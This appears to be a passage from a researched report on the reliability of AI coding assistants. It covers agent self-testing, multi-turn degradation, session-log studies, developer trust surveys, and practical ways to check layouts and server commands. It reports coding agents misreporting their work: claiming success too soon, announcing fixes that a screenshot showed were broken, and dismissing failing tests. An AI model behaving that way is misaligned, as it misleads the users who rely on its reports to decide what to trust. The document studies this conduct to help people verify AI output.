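Agents often write their own tests, but passing them can be weak evidence that the code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the work passed hidden tests 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. Agents usually dismissed failures in their own tests.

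### Long conversations

Each failed fix makes the conversation longer, which is itself a problem. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the details of a task bit by bit instead of all at once. Performance fell by 39% on average over six kinds of task, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover. They often guessed at the missing details and then built on the guess. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the test on maths problems and recovered part of the lost accuracy by deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation.

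*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on programming tasks over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it.

After two failed fixes, opening a new conversation with a full description of the problem may work better than objecting a third time. The experiments with deleted replies and with fresh attempts by small code models both suggest this, but neither tested it on a current coding assistant.

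### Records of real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) records coding-agent sessions from the work of developers who allow public logging. By September 2026 it included almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code. Claude Code users pushed back in 45.7% of turns. Among prompts about the visible interface of websites and applications, the share was 74%, tied for the highest of the 20 topics identified.

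That is the closest thing to a field measurement for CSS, but it isn't an error rate, because the count includes users who changed their minds or disliked a design that worked. A small language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with people on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The logs also leave out sessions in which the user gave up and committed nothing.

Some sessions follow the pattern of the blogger's mobile bug. In one, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections and never checked its assumption. In another, it reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing the feature still broken. Baumann and colleagues count objections rather than consecutive failed fixes, so the typical length of such a sequence is unknown.

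Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), including an early part of the SWE-chat collection. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes, usually by claiming success too soon.

Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution in Tang and colleagues' data, agents fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5% and on their own in only 3.0%. The data include only episodes in which the developer objected, so mistakes that an agent repaired before the user wrote anything are missing. The 3.0% is therefore not the rate at which agents correct themselves, and it doesn't confirm the common complaint that models revise only when someone corrects them. Even in this selection, agents fixed the problem by themselves in about a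 fifth of the resolved episodes involving malformed commands or wrong paths, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the immediate feedback from the shell.

In *Failure as a Process*, some terminal agents working without a user recovered from serious errors and completed the task, while others got stuck in long, unsuccessful repair attempts. The complaint is therefore too strong for agents that run commands and read the output. It fits better where nothing prompts the agent to recheck its work. In *FeatureArc*, agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. In the failed terminal runs from *Failure as a Process*, the decisive mistake typically came at step 7 and was beyond repair by about step 12, but the first visible sign appeared only around step 16.

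## Surveys and experiments on users' trust

When an agent doesn't detect its own mistake, the user has to. In surveys, most developers say they trust AI output only under some condition, often that they can check it. Fewer say they always check. In experiments, people miss many of the errors.

### What developers say

Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to this year's Developer Survey. Of the respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trust the output from AI tools or AI agents in their workflow.

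| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but it changed the answer options between the two surveys. The 2025 survey asked "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools", with answers ranging from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". Of 33,244 respondents, 33% trusted the output and 46% distrusted it (Stack Overflow, 2025). The 87% for 2026 is the sum of the four answers that begin "I trust it". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could choose one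 of these, "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", without having changed their mind.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) draws on an online survey of 1,149 developers in October 2025. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. That figure includes everyone who didn't "completely agree" that they trust it, even those who somewhat agreed. Sonar therefore counts qualified trust as distrust, while Stack Overflow counts it as trust, so the same developer could be in both the 96% and the 87%.

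Sonar also asked whether respondents agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (saving the change to the project's history). Only 48% completely agreed. The other 52% includes people who somewhat agreed and may check most of the time, and 95% of all respondents said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. Neither figure shows what people did, since a developer who skims the changed lines and one who runs the program can both say they checked.

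The amount of code to check is growing. Developers in that survey estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports in its headline figures that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough.

Nearly correct answers are a common complaint. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of 31,476 respondents said they had encountered "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most frequent choice in a list of frustrations. In a 2026 Sonar survey, 61% agreed that "AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable". The Stack Overflow figure includes anyone who had met the problem even once, so it isn't an error rate. Both figures also leave out errors that respondents didn't notice, which matter most here.

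Web developers have similar complaints. The 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey collected data from 7,258 developers (beSpacific, *State of Web Dev AI survey*), and *The State of AI for Web Development* (Greif, 2026) lists hallucinations and inaccuracies among their main problems with AI tools. For server work, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who use AI mainly use it to write code in areas they know, and 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Developers may be cautious about using AI on production systems, but many don't run such systems at all.

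All these respondents volunteered. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and the organisers of the web survey say theirs probably attracted developers who already use AI.

### Whether people notice errors

*Looks Fine to Me* found that people's confidence doesn't indicate whether they caught a silent defect. Older experiments with much weaker models found the same kind of problem.

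In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with answers written by people. They overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, often because it was thorough and well written. They had particular trouble with errors they could find only by running the code or reading long documentation. The answers came from the ChatGPT of 2023, so the 52% figure is out of date. The reasons people gave for missing errors may still apply, since newer models also write thorough, fluent answers.

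Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 worked without one. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into rephrasing their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities. This doesn't prove that distrust made their code safer, because people who know more about security may both trust an assistant less and write better code.

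A second experiment from the same period had less alarming results. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, with or without a Codex-based assistant. The assisted students introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so the effect of an assistant on security probably depends on both.

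### Tone, warnings and highlighting

Assistants could make errors easier to notice by sounding less sure. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

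Length can have the opposite effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This is a reason to be careful with long replies like the one about Duffy's Wi-Fi.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a model's advice, and answer again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, and others saw its uncertain parts highlighted. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't identify the wrong ones, so people who heed it may reject good advice as well.

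Highlighting can help programmers if it marks the code they are likely to edit. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers work with three versions of AI-written code. One had no highlighting, one highlighted the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probabilities, and one highlighted the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the predicted edits helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing, which is consistent with the weak results for token probability in the confidence experiments.

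Predicted edits seem promising for CSS and server commands, though the experiment tested neither. The second model would have to learn from people's corrections to layouts or configurations, so it could not learn from silent failures that nobody corrected.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking everything would use up much of the time an assistant saves. A simple rule is to check when the expected loss from an unnoticed error is greater than the cost of the check:

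p × C > k

Here p is the chance that the answer contains an error the user won't notice in time without checking, C is the extra loss from finding that error late, and k is the effort of checking. C should exclude the work of fixing the error, which the user would have to do in either case.

Suppose p is 20%, an unnoticed error would waste 60 minutes, and a check takes 5 minutes. Skipping the check has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so the check is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when p falls below 5/60, or about 8%.

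The chance of an *unnoticed* error can be much lower than the chance of any error. If 20% of an assistant's commands are wrong but three-quarters of the wrong ones fail at once with a clear message, p is only 5% and the expected loss is 3 minutes. The user may as well run the command and read the output, provided a wrong command can't do harm. The Fedora readers' dispute with Duffy was largely about how small p is.

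Checking a command is more worthwhile when the command is irreversible. Suppose it might delete the only copy of 40 hours' work, or 2,400 minutes. Even a 1% chance of that means an expected loss of 24 minutes, and the 5-minute check saves time on average if the chance is above about 0.2%.

| Situation | p | C (minutes) | Expected loss (minutes) | Worth a 5-minute check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fix | 20% | 60 | 12 | Yes |
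| Ordinary fix, most errors visible | 5% | 60 | 3 | No |
| Command that may delete 40 hours' work | 1% | 2,400 | 24 | Yes |
| The same command at a higher risk, with a backup that takes 15 minutes to restore | 20% | 15 | 3 | No |

As the last row shows, a backup can help more than reading the command more closely, because it reduces the loss from any mistake, including ones the user would not have thought to look for. But the backup has to work, and the user has to notice the damage before a newer backup overwrites the good copy.

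The rule also assumes that the check finds every error. If it finds only half of them, the 12 minutes in the ordinary case fall to 6, barely more than the 5 minutes spent checking. Some losses, such as family photographs or other people's medical records, can't sensibly be converted into minutes. An average doesn't help someone who has lost them, so a user should make a command that risks such a loss reversible or not run it.

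The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that an answer is wrong. The assistant's own percentage and an agent's report of success are poor guides, since both were often too optimistic in the experiments. A user's own record is better. If two of the last ten layout fixes broke something on a phone, a rough estimate for the next fix is a 20% chance of the same, at least until the model changes.

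### Checking a layout

The most useful check is to open the page at several widths, such as 320, 768 and 1,280 pixels, plus any width at which the design is supposed to change. W3C's accessibility guidelines use 320 pixels as the width at which most pages should still work without sideways scrolling.

Testing on a real phone or with the phone presets in Chrome's developer tools can reveal a missing viewport tag, but narrowing a desktop window won't.

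The next step is to test the layout with more difficult content, such as a long heading in place of a short one, an unbroken web address in a narrow column, an empty list, and a list of fifty entries. A layout that only works with convenient content will often break within a minute.

Measurements can find what the eye misses. Typing this line into the browser's console lists the elements that extend past the right edge of the window:

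`[...document.querySelectorAll('*')].filter(e => e.getBoundingClientRect().right > document.documentElement.clientWidth)`

Some entries will be harmless, such as the cells of a wide table that scrolls inside its own box. The others are good places to start looking. An empty list doesn't prove the page is sound, because the line can't detect overlapping elements or text that a container has cut off.

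The browser's inspector shows the computed size of each element and which declarations produced it. It crosses out declarations that the browser has dropped or another rule has overridden. Firefox also explains why some valid declarations have no effect, such as a width set on an inline label. If the assistant says it fixed a sidebar by setting a width, the user can select the sidebar and see whether the new width took effect.

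Finally, the user should open a longer page that uses the same stylesheet. Doing so would have exposed the flaw in Claude's last proposal for the Logfire scrollbar.

### Checking a command

On a server, the first step is to find out what the machine is. The commands below don't change anything, except that they may refresh the package manager's stored lists.

| What to find out | Example |
|---|---|
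| The distribution | `cat /etc/os-release` |
| The first process, which usually identifies the init system | `cat /proc/1/comm` |
| Whether an option exists in the installed version | `man rsync` or `rsync --help` |
| What an installation would change on Debian | `apt-get install --simulate nginx` |
| The same on Fedora | `dnf install --assumeno nginx` |
| The same on Alpine | `apk add --simulate nginx` |
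| Whether nginx accepts an edited configuration | `nginx -t` |

The installed manual is usually a better reference than a web page because it describes the version on that machine. The user should look up every option in the command, including any that the assistant describes as a safety measure. In rsync, a program for copying files, `-n` requests a dry run, which only lists what the program would do. In the text editor sed, `-n` suppresses the normal output, so a user who adds it to a command that edits a file in place, expecting a dry run, can empty the file.

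Some commands, such as `rm`, have no dry run. Before deleting files with a pattern such as `*.log`, the user can run `ls` with the same pattern to see what it matches. Even when a dry run is available, it may not catch every problem. `nginx -t` can confirm that the configuration is valid while the website still shows the wrong page, so the user should load the site afterwards, and again after a reboot if the service should start at boot.

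For a small change, copying the configuration file before editing it can be enough to make the change reversible. For larger changes, a snapshot of a virtual machine saves its whole disk. Changing network settings on a remote machine requires more care, because a mistake can cut the connection needed to fix it. On Ubuntu, `netplan try` applies new settings and restores the old ones after two minutes unless the user confirms them.

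An agent can run most of these checks, and users can sensibly ask it to. But they should look at the browser window or the command's output, not just the agent's summary. A test the agent invented may also fail to check what matters, as the toy model did in the AdaLoRA installation.

### What a beginner can check

Anyone can see that a page slides sideways on a phone, or that `os-release` contains the word "Fedora" while the assistant's instructions contain the word "Debian". It takes more knowledge to decide whether a new CSS rule repairs a fault or hides it, or whether a package on a removal list matters.

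A beginner can have the right information and still not be able to use it. In a 2021 video, the technology presenter Linus Sebastian, who was new to using Linux as his main system, tried to install the game store Steam on a distribution called Pop!_OS. The package manager listed what it would remove, including the desktop, and made him type "Yes, do as I say!" to continue. He typed it and lost the desktop. No AI was involved, and the package manager had given him almost all the information a dry run would.

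Surveys suggest that less experienced developers have slightly more trouble checking AI output. According to BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code*, 66% of them said in Sonar's survey that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 61% of all respondents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 6.1% of people learning to code highly trusted the accuracy of AI output, compared with 2.5% of developers with at least ten years' experience. These figures cover people who program or are learning to, and someone who has never opened a terminal may find checking much harder.

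If a beginner needs 40 minutes to understand a manual page that an administrator can read in 5, the check takes longer than the 12 minutes it would save on average, so the rule for checking favors skipping it. That may be reasonable for a harmless change to a personal web page, where the beginner can try the change and see what happens. For a command that could delete data or lock someone out of a server, the time needed for the check is a reason not to run the command until someone else has looked at it.

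A beginner can also limit the damage from mistakes by trying commands in a virtual machine or editing a copy of the website. If the real machine is the only option, the beginner can do a dry run and show the output to someone more experienced, who may need only a minute to notice that the desktop is on the list of packages to remove.
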